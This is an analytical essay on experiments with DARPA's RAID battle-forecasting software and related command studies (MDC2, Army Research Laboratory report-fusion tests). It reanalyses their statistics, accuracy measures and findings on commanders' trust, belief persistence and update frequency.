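RAID won six of these pairs, with an average lead of 2.8 points. Most of that lead came from pairs 5 and 7, and in the other seven RAID was ahead by only half a point on average. In July, commanders averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Since RAID won 11 pairs in all, it must have won five of the nine in July.

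The simplest test of these results is to count wins and ignore margins. If RAID and the staff were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of RAID winning at least 11 of the 18 pairs would be 63,004 / 262,144, or about 0.24.

A paired t-test also takes the margins into account. It divides the average lead by the amount that chance would typically add to or subtract from that average:

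t = average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √number of pairs).

For April, the standard deviation of the leads was 5.21 points, so t = 2.78 / (5.21 / √9) = 1.60. With nine pairs (8 degrees of freedom), a t at least this high would occur about 7.4% of the time if the advisers were equally good. Kott and Ownby report this as a significance of 92.6%. Researchers usually require at least 95%, and often use a stricter test that also allows for RAID being worse.

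For July, Ownby and Kott report a standard deviation of 10 points and a significance of 81%, but they don't say whether the standard deviation is for the leads or the scores. If it is for the leads, t = 3.2 / (10 / √9) = 0.96 and the significance is about 82%, close enough to the reported figure given the rounding. If it is for each group's scores, and the test ignored the pairing, the significance would be about 75%. The first reading fits better and matches the April calculation. On that reading, luck alone would give RAID a lead at least this large almost one time in five.

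The 95% confidence interval for RAID's true lead in April runs from −1.2 to +6.8 points. For July, on the same reading of the standard deviation, it runs from −4.5 to +10.9. Combining all 18 pairs gives a lead of about 3 points and a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Even that combined figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation assumes the pairs were independent, but the same commanders played several of them, and the software changed between experiments. Ownby and Kott also discarded a few pairs because something had contaminated the comparison. That may have been proper, but they don't say whether they decided before seeing the scores. If two of the discarded pairs favored the staff, including them would have changed the count from 11–7 to 11–9.

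The experimenters would have needed about 60 pairs of games for an 80% chance of passing the usual one-sided significance test, assuming that RAID's true lead was 3.2 points and that the leads varied as much as they appear to have in July. Playing those games would have taken 40 to 60 days at the two or three games a day that Kott and Milks report.

DARPA's target was only for RAID to match a larger staff, and the results support that better than they support a claim that RAID was superior. The April interval makes it unlikely that RAID was more than about a point worse, but the July interval allows for a deficit of 4 or 5 points. A program that roughly equals four experienced advisers would still be valuable to a company commander who has none. According to STILMAN Advanced Strategies, DARPA approved RAID for its second phase in September 2005.

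RAID's movement forecasts were twice as accurate as the staff's, but its scores were only about 3 points higher. A forecast that is 50 meters off may still show which street Red will take, so halving the error would not change Blue's decision. Complete information also let commanders see when a forecast had failed and correct their plans. But Kott and colleagues found that, across the RAID program, more accurate estimates of Red went with better scores. Some of that link could arise because an enemy who behaves predictably is easier both to forecast and to beat.

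### Commanders who had to follow the advice

Blue commanders with RAID had to follow its general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. If RAID recommended moving a platoon to the police station, the commander could choose a safer street or have the Strykers lead the way, but could not keep the platoon at the school, even if the forecast looked wrong.

Ownby and Kott imposed this rule so that the scores would reflect RAID's advice. Without it, a commander could have rejected the recommendations and won through personal skill, and RAID would have received the credit. A stubborn commander could also have made good software look useless. STILMAN Advanced Strategies describes a similar obligation in the July 2006 games, "for the purity of the experiment".

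The rule makes sense for testing advice, but it removes the choice that researchers need to observe to study trust. Suppose RAID makes ten recommendations in a battle, eight good and two bad. A commander who follows all ten gets eight right, while one who recognizes the two bad ones and has a good alternative each time gets all ten right. One who rejects two at random will probably reject good ones and get fewer than eight right. The 2005 scores come only from commanders of the first kind. Commanders who were free to reject advice might have done better or worse, depending on whether they could tell good advice from bad.

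The flank decision is therefore weak evidence about trust as well. The commander used the "cowardly" label sensibly, but Ownby and Kott do not say what RAID recommended for the flank. If it recommended pressing on, the rule already favored that choice. Better evidence would come from a case where RAID's recommendation conflicted with the commander's judgment and the commander was free to follow either.

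The Blue commanders said afterwards that they had been more effective with RAID. They credited its more accurate forecasts of Red and the detail in its plans for Blue, which helped them see why timing and coordination mattered. This suggests that the recommendations helped in addition to the predictions. The games don't show how much each contributed, because commanders with RAID always received both. The commanders also knew which games had used RAID, which could have influenced their opinions.

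### Missing comparisons

No commander played without help, so the games cannot show whether either kind of adviser improved on the commander's own judgment. In July, commanders averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. If an unaided commander would have averaged 60, both RAID and the staff added more than 12 points. If the unaided average would have been 74, RAID added 1.5 points and the staff lowered the score by 1.7.

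The second case is plausible because commanders could see every unit on both sides, which made advice about the enemy less necessary, and because talking to four advisers takes attention away from the map. Company commanders usually fight without a staff, so an unaided commander also most closely resembled the people who might one day use RAID.

Ownby and Kott left out this comparison because they wanted to measure RAID's predictions against those of experienced soldiers. They say they were not trying to copy any existing command arrangement. They could grade the forecasts a staff produced, but a commander working alone might have kept most forecasts unspoken. Playing each battle without aid would also have required another game from the same starting positions, giving the commander one more chance to learn the scenario.

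The update interval stayed at 15 minutes throughout. Ownby and Kott give no reason for choosing that figure. They wanted to compare two sources of advice under the same conditions, and a constant interval was enough for that. However, these games do not show whether commanders would have done better with updates every 5 or 30 minutes.

RAID took an average of two minutes to produce each update, so the seven scheduled pauses in a two-hour battle meant 14 minutes of waiting for the computer. Pausing every 5 minutes instead would have meant 23 pauses and 46 minutes of waiting, not counting the time the commander needed to read the update and decide.

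A shorter interval might also have changed how Blue fought. Suppose two Red targets look almost equally attractive, so RAID recommends sending the reserve south at minute 30, north at minute 35 and south again at minute 40. Under the 2005 rule, the reserve would have had to keep turning around, while a commander free to ignore the advice could have left it in the middle of town and waited.

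## Later RAID wargames: advice when the commander asked for it

In the 2005 games, an update came at every pause whether or not the commander wanted one. Kott and Milks describe other RAID games, in which the commander clicked a button to see the software's estimate of the enemy and got no new estimate until the next click.

They describe the experiments of 2004 to 2006 as one series, so their account overlaps with the games of April and July 2005. Most of its details fit the program's second phase better. Ownby and Kott had planned that phase with a largely hidden enemy, communication delays and active-duty soldiers as Blue's staff.

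### A hidden enemy and a busy commander

About every six months, the experimenters ran 20 to 30 games over two weeks. A staff of four advised the commander in half of the games, and RAID replaced the staff in the other half. Kott and Milks write that every game had its own mission and starting positions, and that the experimenters divided the games at random into two groups that military experts considered comparable. They do not mention the matched pairs of 2005. With only 10 to 15 games in each group, two or three unusually hard battles in one group could still shift the results.

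Before each battle, the control cell told Blue the positions of about 20 to 25% of the Red force, or four or five of Red's usual 20 teams. Blue had to guess the rest. The commander then had 15 to 30 minutes to plan. During the fight, Blue learned only what its soldiers and sensors could plausibly detect, such as several fighters with rocket launchers on a roof 400 meters away, or machine-gun fire from a window.

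Commanders gave orders almost nonstop, though lulls of two to five minutes were common. Kott and Milks mention no scheduled pauses, so a commander presumably had to request advice, wait for it and read it during a lull, or stop directing the platoons for a while. The games took place in a comfortable conference room, with no attempt to reproduce the strain of combat.

Another difference was that a staff officer who noticed something odd near the clinic could interrupt the commander, while RAID showed its full estimate only after a click. A commander who suspected nothing had little reason to click, and so might have lost a battle with RAID available even if its estimate was good.

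### How often commanders asked

Commanders typically asked for an estimate every 5 to 15 minutes, depending on their style and the state of the battle. That is roughly 8 to 24 requests in a two-hour game. A 2005 game of the same length had seven scheduled updates, which is close to the slowest rate commanders typically chose.

Kott and Milks report that RAID took between 30 and 300 seconds to answer, which they say was acceptable to users. But they cite Ownby and Kott's 2006 paper for these figures, which match DARPA's targets of 300 seconds for the first phase and 30 seconds for the third. The range may therefore reflect DARPA's targets rather than the response times commanders experienced.

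How often commanders ask for advice depends on how long they must wait for it as well as on how much they need it. A commander can ask out of curiosity when the wait is 30 seconds, but when it is five minutes, one who asks every five minutes is always waiting for an answer. The rules may also have discouraged requests. Where commanders had to follow RAID's recommendations, as in July 2006, a request could commit them to a plan they disliked.

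Nobody assigned commanders to different request rates, so we cannot tell from the pattern which rate works best. As a hypothetical example, asking every 5 minutes instead of every 15 could add 2 points to the score in an easy battle and 4 in a hard one, while commanders could also ask more often when they are in trouble.

| | Easy battles | Hard battles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander asks every 5 minutes | 2 games, 84 points each | 8 games, 70 points each | 72.8 |
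| Commander asks every 15 minutes | 8 games, 82 points each | 2 games, 66 points each | 78.8 |

Frequent requests for advice seem to lower scores by 6 points overall, although they helped in both kinds of battle. If the most experienced commanders ask most often, frequent requests can also look more helpful than they are, because the scores will partly reflect the commanders' experience. To measure the effect of request frequency itself, experimenters would have to assign it at random.

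Kott and Milks also don't report what prompted each request or whether the commander changed the plan afterward. Some requests may have led to new orders, while others may only have confirmed that the current plan looked sound.

### Grading the software against a staff

The obvious way to grade an estimate is to compare it with the truth. Let S be Red's actual situation and S′ RAID's estimate of it, and let |S − S′| be the distance between the two. RAID passes if

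P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ,

where δ is the largest acceptable error and θ is the lowest acceptable probability of staying below it. With δ at 100 meters and θ at 0.6, RAID would have to be less than 100 meters off more than 60% of the time.

Because the error depends partly on how cunning Red is, Kott and Milks replaced the fixed limit with the error of a human staff. If S″ is the staff's estimate, RAID passes if

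P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ.

This removes the effect of Red's deception only if the staff and RAID make similar estimates from the same reports, but the experiment was meant to find out how their estimates differ. If Red sets up a decoy at the waterworks that fools the staff but not RAID, the staff's error rises while RAID's stays the same, so the gap between them still depends on Red's deception.

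The formula also requires two estimates of the same moment in the same battle. In Kott and Milks's account, the staff and RAID played in different games, so their errors can be compared overall but not battle by battle. Suppose both had estimated Red's positions in the same three battles, and RAID was off by 60, 100 and 10 meters while the staff was off by 50, 90 and 120. RAID's errors would be smaller overall, but the staff would have been closer in two of the three battles.

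### Half the enemy within 76 meters

Kott and Milks adapted a measure of weapon accuracy, called circular error probable, to express the error in a map of estimated positions as one number. For a weapon, it is the radius within which half of the shots land. They drew a circle around every estimated Red position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the actual positions. That radius was the error. They had considered standard mathematical measures, but one took too much computing and military experts found others hard to relate to a battle.

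The new measure ignores the worse half of an estimate. Suppose Red has four teams, and two advisers estimate where they are.

| | Distance from each real team to the nearest estimated position | Radius that captures two teams | Radius that captures three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 20, 60, 300 and 500 m | 60 m | 300 m |
| Adviser B | 70, 80, 90 and 100 m | 80 m | 90 m |

Adviser A gets the better score even though it lost track of half the enemy. A commander worried about an ambush would probably prefer Adviser B. Kott and Milks acknowledge the problem, and say that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the enemy instead of 50% could change the conclusions significantly. As they describe it, the measure also doesn't penalize extra guesses, so an adviser who marked every building in town would contain half the enemy within very small circles.

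On this measure, 60% of RAID's estimates had an error of 76 meters or less, and 60% of the staff's had an error of 115 meters or less. The error was 50 meters or less in 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's. The 60% is a share of estimates, not of Red's teams. In each of those RAID estimates, at least half of the teams were within 76 meters of a position RAID had marked, and the rest could have been any distance away.

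These figures concern where Red was at the time, not where it would go next. Kott and Milks took them from curves fitted to the data and don't report the number of estimates or a margin of error. Like the 2005 forecasts, the estimates improved as a battle went on, so a later request generally produced a better estimate.

The age of the staff's estimates may explain part of the gap. Kott and Milks say in one passage that the staff updated its on-screen picture of the enemy every few minutes, and in another that it generated new estimates about every 15 minutes. Perhaps officers adjusted a sketch often and completed the full data form less often. RAID's log, by contrast, contained a position for each unit at one-minute intervals.

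The two advisers' errors differed by 39 meters, a distance that a Red team walking at 1 meter a second covers in 39 seconds. If the experimenters compared a staff estimate that was several minutes old with Red's latest positions, they were partly measuring how far Red had moved. Kott and Milks do not say how old the staff's estimates were when they graded them.

### Do better estimates win battles?

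Kott and colleagues found that scores rose with the accuracy of the estimates, but they don't say by how much. The natural explanation is that a commander who knows where the enemy is can avoid ambushes and send troops where they are needed.

Doing well in the battle could also improve the estimates. Suppose Blue takes the police station early and is already winning when it puts soldiers on the roof. The soldiers spot three hidden Red teams, which improves the estimate of Red. Practice could also improve both the estimates and the scores, if commanders and software developers learned from one experiment to the next.

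The random division of games offers a better test, because chance, not the course of the battle, decided whether a commander got RAID. If RAID's estimates were more accurate and its commanders also scored higher, accuracy could well be the reason. Kott and Milks report the accuracy but not the scores. Both are available for the 2005 games, but the RAID commanders' higher scores could have been luck. Even a clear lead would not have shown that accuracy was the cause, since RAID also recommended moves.

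An experimenter could isolate the effect of accuracy by shifting the estimated positions on the commander's map by 100 meters in randomly chosen games and changing nothing else. If scores were lower in those games, the reduced accuracy would be the reason.

### The cost of waiting

If the battle isn't paused while the computer runs, its estimate of the enemy's position goes out of date. An enemy walking at 1 meter a second moves 120 meters during a 120-second computation, which is more than RAID's 76-meter error. The table shows how a 76-meter error grows if the Red team walks at a right angle to the line between its real and estimated positions.

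| Computation time | Distance Red walks | Error when the estimate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 m | 82 m |
| 120 seconds | 120 m | 142 m |
| 300 seconds | 300 m | 309 m |

After two minutes, the error would be 44 meters if the team had walked straight toward its estimated position and past it, and 196 meters if it had walked straight away. If the team had walked at a right angle, RAID's estimate would be more accurate than a brand-new staff estimate, which has a 115-meter error, for only about 86 seconds. But if the staff's estimate were also two minutes old, its error would be 166 meters, and RAID's would still be 24 meters smaller.

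The table overstates the loss of accuracy for teams that are lying in wait, because they aren't moving. It also leaves out RAID's forecast. If the software correctly predicts a team's route, the commander can look up where the team should be now instead of where it was two minutes ago. The loss of accuracy from waiting is then only the error in the forecast.

Blue's own orders are harder to correct for. Suppose the commander asks for an update at minute 30, while the reserve is at the school, and sends the reserve north at minute 31. The answer at minute 32 is still based on the reserve being at the school, so both the predicted attack and the recommended response may no longer make sense. A commander who gives orders nonstop will often have this problem. Asking during a lull helps, but if the lull lasts only two minutes, it is over by the time the answer arrives.

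### Field trials with soldiers

In August 2007, the Army tried RAID with live troops at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Kott, the program's manager, writes in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008), a repost of a December 2007 magazine article, that a company commander and subordinates used it in a command vehicle. The battalion's staff had it on a workstation at their command post, and a platoon leader could see its estimates on FBCB2, the vehicle command system. Kott and Milks place the Army's live trials at Fort Monmouth, but they are probably describing the Fort Dix trial, since the organization that ran it had its headquarters at Fort Monmouth.

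RAID read friendly positions and reports of enemy sightings from FBCB2, and the company commander or the battalion's intelligence officer could add assumptions. It marked likely ambushes, roadside bombs, hidden enemy positions and routes of infiltration or retreat. During a typical mission of several hours, it answered dozens of requests from the people in the vehicle. Twenty-four requests in four hours, for example, would be one every 10 minutes, which is within the range from the wargames. But several people shared the vehicle, so each may have asked much less often.

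Kott describes the soldiers' feedback as encouraging and says they suggested more features. The article doesn't report the software's error in meters or describe a comparison group. The soldiers found the software worth consulting repeatedly, but they might have felt the same about a program whose mistakes they couldn't notice.

Isolating RAID's effect would have been difficult in such a trial anyway. Defense One's *Army puts FCS network through paces in demo* (2008) describes the project's exercise at Fort Dix the next summer, which involved a convoy of modified Humvees full of network equipment and experimental antennas. With so much new equipment in use, many things besides RAID could have made a mission go better or worse.

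In the article, two retired generals describe how commanders might use RAID. Waldo Freeman, who advised DARPA on the program and was skeptical at first, thought its most important benefit was helping commanders under pressure think about the tactical problem. Wayne Hall suggested using a predicted enemy action to decide where to point sensors. For example, if RAID predicts an ambush in the market, the commander can send a drone to look before moving the reserve. Even a commander who doesn't yet trust the prediction can use it this way if there is time to check.

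In November 2007, the Army gave Stilman's company a two-year contract to connect RAID to FBCB2 and demonstrate it in further exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007) describes plans to display several possible enemy futures, including the most likely and the most dangerous. Commanders would also be able to change the assumptions and see how the forecast changed. Both features would make it easier to judge when a forecast was fragile.

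### Results from the later phases

The repost of Kott's article reproduces the conditions DARPA set for continuing to fund RAID. From the second phase on, the software's share of wrong predictions, counting both false alarms and missed enemy actions, could be no higher than that of human experts. The larger staff whose battle scores RAID had to match was supposed to have five to seven members. The staff in Kott and Milks's games had only four, which may have made the comparison easier for RAID.

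DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) lists an experiment on concealment and deception as complete. It also reports that an operator of the Army's intelligence system, DCGS-A, prepared better intelligence products with RAID than unaided analysts did. The 2005 games had no such comparison with unaided work, though this one involved analysts rather than commanders. The document gives no figures and does not explain how the products were judged.

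Kott's article describes RAID's predictions as comparable to the staff's and occasionally significantly more accurate. Stilman, who co-developed the software, writes in a summary of a talk that RAID produced four-hour courses of action for urban combat in Baghdad that were consistently better than the staff's. He gives no scores there, and both men had a stake in the program, so Kott's more modest description is safer.

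DARPA may have collected enough data to settle the matter. According to UCD Engineering News' *linguistic geometry*, DARPA and the Army tested RAID in six experiments. If all six were as large as those Kott and Milks describe, they included 120 to 180 games, enough for a good chance of detecting a lead as large as the one in July 2005. Changes to the software between experiments would have complicated the analysis, though. Kott and Milks published the accuracy curves but not the battle scores.

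## Commanders who misread correct information: the MDC2 experiments

In the RAID games, human staffs often understood Red less accurately than the reports they received allowed. Researchers in another DARPA program, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control (MDC2), studied this problem from 2004 to 2007. They recorded what commanders could have known at each moment of a battle and compared it with what the commanders understood.

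### Trading armor for information

At the time, the US Army was considering a force of fast, lightly armored vehicles with drones, ground sensors and accurate long-range weapons. Crews would rely much less on thick armor and more on finding and destroying the enemy from far away. According to Kott and colleagues, the worry behind the experiments was that soldiers might be unable to absorb all the information this way of fighting required.

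MDC2 grew out of an earlier project that built a command system for a single unit. DARPA's *Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control* (2003), a call for proposals, describes a single display that combined functions previously spread over separate systems. Its designers wanted the user to be "informed but not overburdened". MDC2 would extend the system to several units, their higher headquarters and soldiers on foot. DARPA also wanted commanders to manage with a much smaller staff (DARPA, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet*, 2006), which would leave fewer people to catch a commander's mistakes.

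In the experiments, US Army soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles and fought simulated battles against a live Red force of military professionals. Software continuously combined all incoming data into a shared picture of the battlefield. Other tools helped the soldiers direct sensors, move vehicles and check the results of long-range fire. Kott and colleagues do not mention RAID-style forecasts of Red's moves, so MDC2 is better evidence about how commanders handle information than about how they handle advice.

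### Right about 60% of the time

Instruments and observers tracked the true state of the battle, the information available to Blue, and what Blue's soldiers understood. The researchers inferred this understanding from what the soldiers said and did. The measures accounted for the number, location, condition and importance of Red's units.

Suppose Red has ten vehicles in a forest. Blue's sensors detect eight, but the commander prepares to meet only three. The commander's estimate leaves out two vehicles because no sensor found them, and five because the commander misread the available information. More drones might find the two undetected vehicles, but they would not correct the misreading.

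Commanders' assessments of the available information were right only about 60% of the time. Kott and colleagues do not report how many battles or commanders this figure covers, or how the researchers decided whether an assessment was right. They also give no figure for commanders using older equipment, so it is unclear whether the new displays made comprehension better or worse. Some soldiers may have understood a report without mentioning or acting on it, which would make the figure too low.

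Commanders also thought their picture of the battle was more complete and accurate than it was. Kott and colleagues suspect that the advanced sensors and displays made them feel "I can see it all." A commander who feels that way has little reason to request an update, so those who most need on-demand advice may not ask for it.

### More than half of decisions went to finding the enemy

Finding the enemy had become the hardest part of the commanders' job, and shooting had become the easiest. More than half of all decisions were about getting more information, and many commanders concentrated on managing sensors and delegated other tasks.

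The sensors varied in what they could detect, how much ground they covered and how old their reports were. They also belonged to different organizations, with different rules about who could move them and when. Commanders lost track of which areas the sensors had covered and often didn't notice gaps that made an ambush more likely.

A map can hide such a gap. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Red is in a forest. A drone that would spot Red 80% of the time flies over and finds nothing. The chance that Red is there falls to

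0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.12.

If no drone has flown over, the chance is still 40%. But on a map that shows only detected enemies, the forest looks empty in both cases. Shading the areas that no sensor had searched recently would let the commander see the difference.

Commanders also struggled to tell whether long-range fire had destroyed its target. A vehicle that has stopped moving may be a wreck, or its crew may be waiting. If the commander guesses wrong, Blue either wastes another shot or drives into range of a working gun.

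RAID mostly recommended where to move troops, which would have addressed less than half of these commanders' decisions. Its predictions could have helped with the rest by showing where to send a drone, as one of the retired generals in Kott's 2007 article suggested.

### How belief persistence works

Kott and colleagues say a common cause of the misreadings was "a kind of" belief persistence, the tendency to hold on to a belief after evidence contradicts it.

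Suppose a commander thinks there is a 90% chance that Red's main force is in a village and a 10% chance that it is in a forest. Three independent reports then arrive, each three times as likely if the force is in the forest as if it is in the village.

1. A ground sensor picks up engine noise near the forest. The commander puts it down to farm tractors and stays at 10%, but the chance should rise to 25%.
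2. A drone photographs fresh vehicle tracks leading into the trees. The commander assumes that a small patrol made them. The chance should now be 50%.
3. Another drone detects heat under the trees. The commander suspects a decoy. The chance should now be 75%.
4. A decision aid that has counted all three reports estimates that Red is in the forest. The commander is still at 10%, so the estimate looks like a mistake.

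The percentages come from the odds for the forest, which start at 1 to 9 and triple with each report, to 3 to 9, 9 to 9 and finally 27 to 9. Each of the commander's explanations is plausible on its own, but going back to 10% every time is a mistake, because the tractors, the patrol and the decoy would all have to be there for the original belief to still be justified.

Even a commander who respects the software may now reject its estimate. If the commander thinks the software is right four times in five, its estimate multiplies the odds that Red is in the forest by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. That is a 31% chance, so the commander concludes that the software is probably wrong. To believe the estimate, the commander would have to think the software is right more than nine times in ten. This last update is sound, but it starts from a belief the commander should have revised three reports earlier.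 If Red then stays hidden, the commander may remember the estimate as a false alarm and trust the next one less.

Showing commanders the three reports together might work better than urging them to trust the software, since they would have to explain all three at once. Commanders can also have good reason to resist. If Red placed one group of decoys that produced the noise, the tracks and the heat, the three reports provide little more evidence than one, and the chance should be nearer 25% than 75%. But the commander would need some evidence of decoys besides the reports being unwelcome.

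Kott and colleagues do not say how many of the misreadings came from belief persistence. An overloaded commander who missed all three reports would also still believe that Red was in the village. Asking commanders about each report afterwards could help separate the two causes, because an overloaded commander would not remember the report, while a commander with belief persistence would explain it away. Kott and colleagues write that commanders often dismissed or misinterpreted correct information, which suggests that overload was not the only problem.

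### Too cautious or too bold

When commanders overestimated Red's strength, they slowed their advance unnecessarily to collect more information. When they underestimated it, they came into close contact with Red before they knew enough, which made Blue more vulnerable.

The second error was especially dangerous for a lightly armored force. Blue's information advantage over Red was a key predictor of the outcome in MDC2. Red's sensors were weaker and worked only at short range, so Blue lost part of that advantage by moving close. Blue's soldiers learned from experience that they had to limit what Red could see.

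A commander who overestimates Red and waits at a distance loses time, but may find out that the threat is small before anyone gets hurt. One who underestimates Red may discover the mistake by being ambushed. The first commander is also likely to refuse a correct recommendation to advance, and the second to ignore a correct warning.

### Familiar patterns in RAID's staffs

RAID's human staffs made a similar error when they clung to a familiar enemy pattern. The software had no experience or intuition, yet its estimates were more accurate on average, so the reports must have contained information that the staffs failed to use. Military experts and psychologists found many similarities between the staffs' reasoning and the software's, and Kott and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy mainly to human biases.

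Patterns are useful because they save time. If Red rushes the nearest building in eight games out of ten, a staff that always expects a rush will be right 80% of the time with almost no effort. A staff that changes its mind at every odd report may do worse. The pattern becomes harmful when the staff keeps to it despite strong evidence that Red is doing something else. RAID's staffs were especially exposed to this mistake because they typically faced five or six retired officers who, according to Kott and Milks, followed no fixed plan and tried to be hard to predict.

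RAID also relied on fixed assumptions. Its ghosts predicted a team's next move from that team's recent behavior, and Linguistic Geometry was based on the assumption that Red would play well. Red could have exploited either one. But the software and a staff would often be wrong for different reasons, so it is worth sending a drone to check when they disagree.

Bias may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, since forgetting and distraction probably contributed. Ownby and Kott planned extra measurements in RAID's second phase to find out why RAID did better than the staff. Kott and colleagues' later account does not estimate how much of the gap came from bias, memory or attention.

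### Consultation in MDC2

Commanders in MDC2 consulted subordinates, other commanders and their superiors, but this did not always help them correct a fixed belief. Kott and colleagues describe seven such consultations in one experiment. Three improved the commander's awareness, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. With so few episodes, the true share of helpful ones could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

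Consultation can reinforce an error when a commander takes silence for agreement. Suppose a commander thinks Red is in the village and mentions this to a platoon leader, who is looking at the same screen and doesn't object. The commander becomes more confident, although neither has learned anything new.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when people have looked at different things. Suppose there are two equally likely places where Red could be, and three officers each have a 70% chance of picking the right one. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

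0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If three people each have a 70% chance of being right, and two of them simply accept the third's judgment, the group's chance is still 70%. In the MDC2 experiments, Kott and colleagues found that consultation did not help commanders notice missing information. Commanders and their subordinates were looking at the same picture of the battle, so they often had the same gaps in what they knew.

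Commanders still needed to talk to their subordinates to explain their intent. Many assumed that the shared screen made it obvious, but their subordinates could not tell from the screen what the commander wanted. A platoon leader who sees the reserve moving south on the map doesn't know whether the commander wants to attack or to block a retreat. Subordinates who don't understand the commander's intent may be less willing to act on their own. Cutting consultation to save the commander's attention could therefore make the plan harder to carry out.

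### Did consultation cause the errors?

Frequent conferring in RAID's staffs was linked to poor estimates, but hard battles may have caused both. When Red was well hidden, the staff would have had more to discuss and its estimates would have been worse.

The timing of the discussions could have had a similar effect. If staffs talked most in the opening minutes, when they knew least about Red, discussion would have coincided with poor estimates even if it did no harm. This matters only if the researchers compared moments within a game rather than whole games, and Kott and colleagues do not say which they did.

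Kott and Milks report that how staffs worked together depended on the commander's style, and that the experimenters assigned games to commanders at random. Talkative commanders should therefore not have had harder battles on average, so if their staffs had a worse picture of Red, harder battles are unlikely to be the reason. But talkative commanders may also have been less skilled, and each experiment had only a few commanders to compare.

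Comparing the staff's error before and after each discussion would be more revealing. The experimenters recorded discussions and estimates throughout each game. If a staff's error rose from 100 meters before a discussion to 140 meters after it, the discussion may have made the estimate worse. If the error had already reached 140 meters before anyone spoke, confusion probably prompted the discussion. Kott and colleagues do not publish this comparison.

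The MDC2 episodes are better evidence that consultation can cause errors, because observers could see how each conversation changed the commander's understanding. They do not show how much of the RAID correlation has the same cause. Experimenters could find out by randomly assigning half the staffs to confer whenever they like and the other half to confer only during scheduled pauses.

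## Experiments on how often updates arrive

RAID's 2005 games tested only one update interval, 15 minutes. Other researchers have varied how often people receive information, though their participants managed shop inventory, drones or storm warnings instead of infantry.

The case for frequent updates is that a plan becomes outdated as the enemy moves. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, mostly US Army researchers, expect future commanders to have less time for each decision. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), they propose AI that adjusts a course of action in real time as the battle changes. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiment.

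The argument against frequent updates is that reading them takes attention away from the battle, and that they may reflect only noise, or random variation that doesn't help predict what will happen next. A commander who reacts to noise could move the reserve needlessly.

### A model of the best interval

Let T be the update interval in minutes. Suppose events that call for a change of plan happen r times a minute, and each costs Blue c points for every minute until the next update. An event can happen at any point in the interval, so the average wait is T/2, and stale advice costs rcT/2 points a minute. If reading an update costs k points, attention costs k/T points a minute. The total cost per minute,

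rcT/2 + k/T,

is lowest when its two parts are equal, which happens at T = √(2k / rc).

For illustration, suppose such an event happens every 20 minutes (r = 0.05), each one lowers the score by 0.4 points a minute until the next update, and reading an update lowers it by 1 point. The best interval is then √(2 / 0.02) = 10 minutes.

| Update interval | Points lost per hour to stale advice | Points lost per hour to reading | Total |
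|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Results at intervals of 10 and 15 minutes differ by only one point an hour, so experimenters would need a great many battles to tell them apart. They could detect a very bad interval much more easily.

Noise makes the best interval longer. If one update in ten prompts a needless move that loses 5 points, the average loss per update rises by half a point, and the best interval lengthens to about 12 minutes.

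Pausing the battle shortens the best interval between updates, because nothing happens while the commander reads. If reading an update then loses the commander only 0.25 points, the best interval is 5 minutes without noise and nearly 9 minutes with noise. An interval that works well in a paused wargame may therefore be too short for a running battle.

### Nine reports were no better than one

In 2016, a team led by the US Army Research Laboratory published two experiments on whether people can use more information in a simulated command task. In the first, 24 of the laboratory's civilian employees each controlled four units on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A hidden target appeared every 15 seconds and did not move. Text reports gave its possible location, and the player sent a unit to capture it. Units moved one square every three seconds.

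Each report had a 50% chance of naming the right square and was otherwise off by one square, horizontally or vertically. If a report put a target at C7, the target had to be at C7, B7, D7, C6 or C8. If another report put the same target at C9, it had to be at C9, B9, D9, C8 or C10. Only C8 is on both lists, so the target had to be there, even though both reports were wrong.

Two matching reports prove less. If the target is at C7, a report names C7 half the time. If it is in a neighboring square, a report names C7 one time in eight, assuming errors are equally likely in each direction. After two reports of C7, the chance that the target is there is

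0.5² / (0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 0.80.

Players received one, five or nine reports on each target, in separate rounds of 18 targets.

| Reports per target | Reports per minute | Average time to capture a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19.05 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | 21.10 seconds |
| 9 | 36 | 21.14 seconds |

The experiment shows that players failed to benefit from more reports, but not that more reports did harm, because differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The researchers also ran an "ideal observer", a program that received the same reports at the same moments, moved its units under the same rules and combined the reports perfectly. It was much faster with five reports than with one, and slightly faster still with nine. Old reports stayed on the screen, so memory was probably not the players' problem.

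All the reports on a target arrived within 16 seconds, so they came faster when there were more of them. With nine reports, a new one arrived about every two seconds. Players may have had too many reports to combine, or too little time to combine them. Experimenters could separate these explanations by giving everyone five reports, over 8 seconds in some rounds and 16 in others.

A commander at a pause has time to compare reports, and in the wargames RAID had already combined them into one picture. The ideal observer did the same job in this experiment, so the result supports letting software combine reports more than it supports making updates less frequent. The targets also never moved, so no report went out of date, and the players had less to gain from a new report than a commander tracking a moving enemy would.

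### Mislabeled sources and shared screens

The team's second experiment used 28 pairs of students. In each pair, one student read the reports and marked likely targets on the map, and the other moved the units. Each target had four reports from two sources, one of which was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. In some rounds the screen labeled the sources correctly, in others it swapped the labels, and in the rest it showed no labels.

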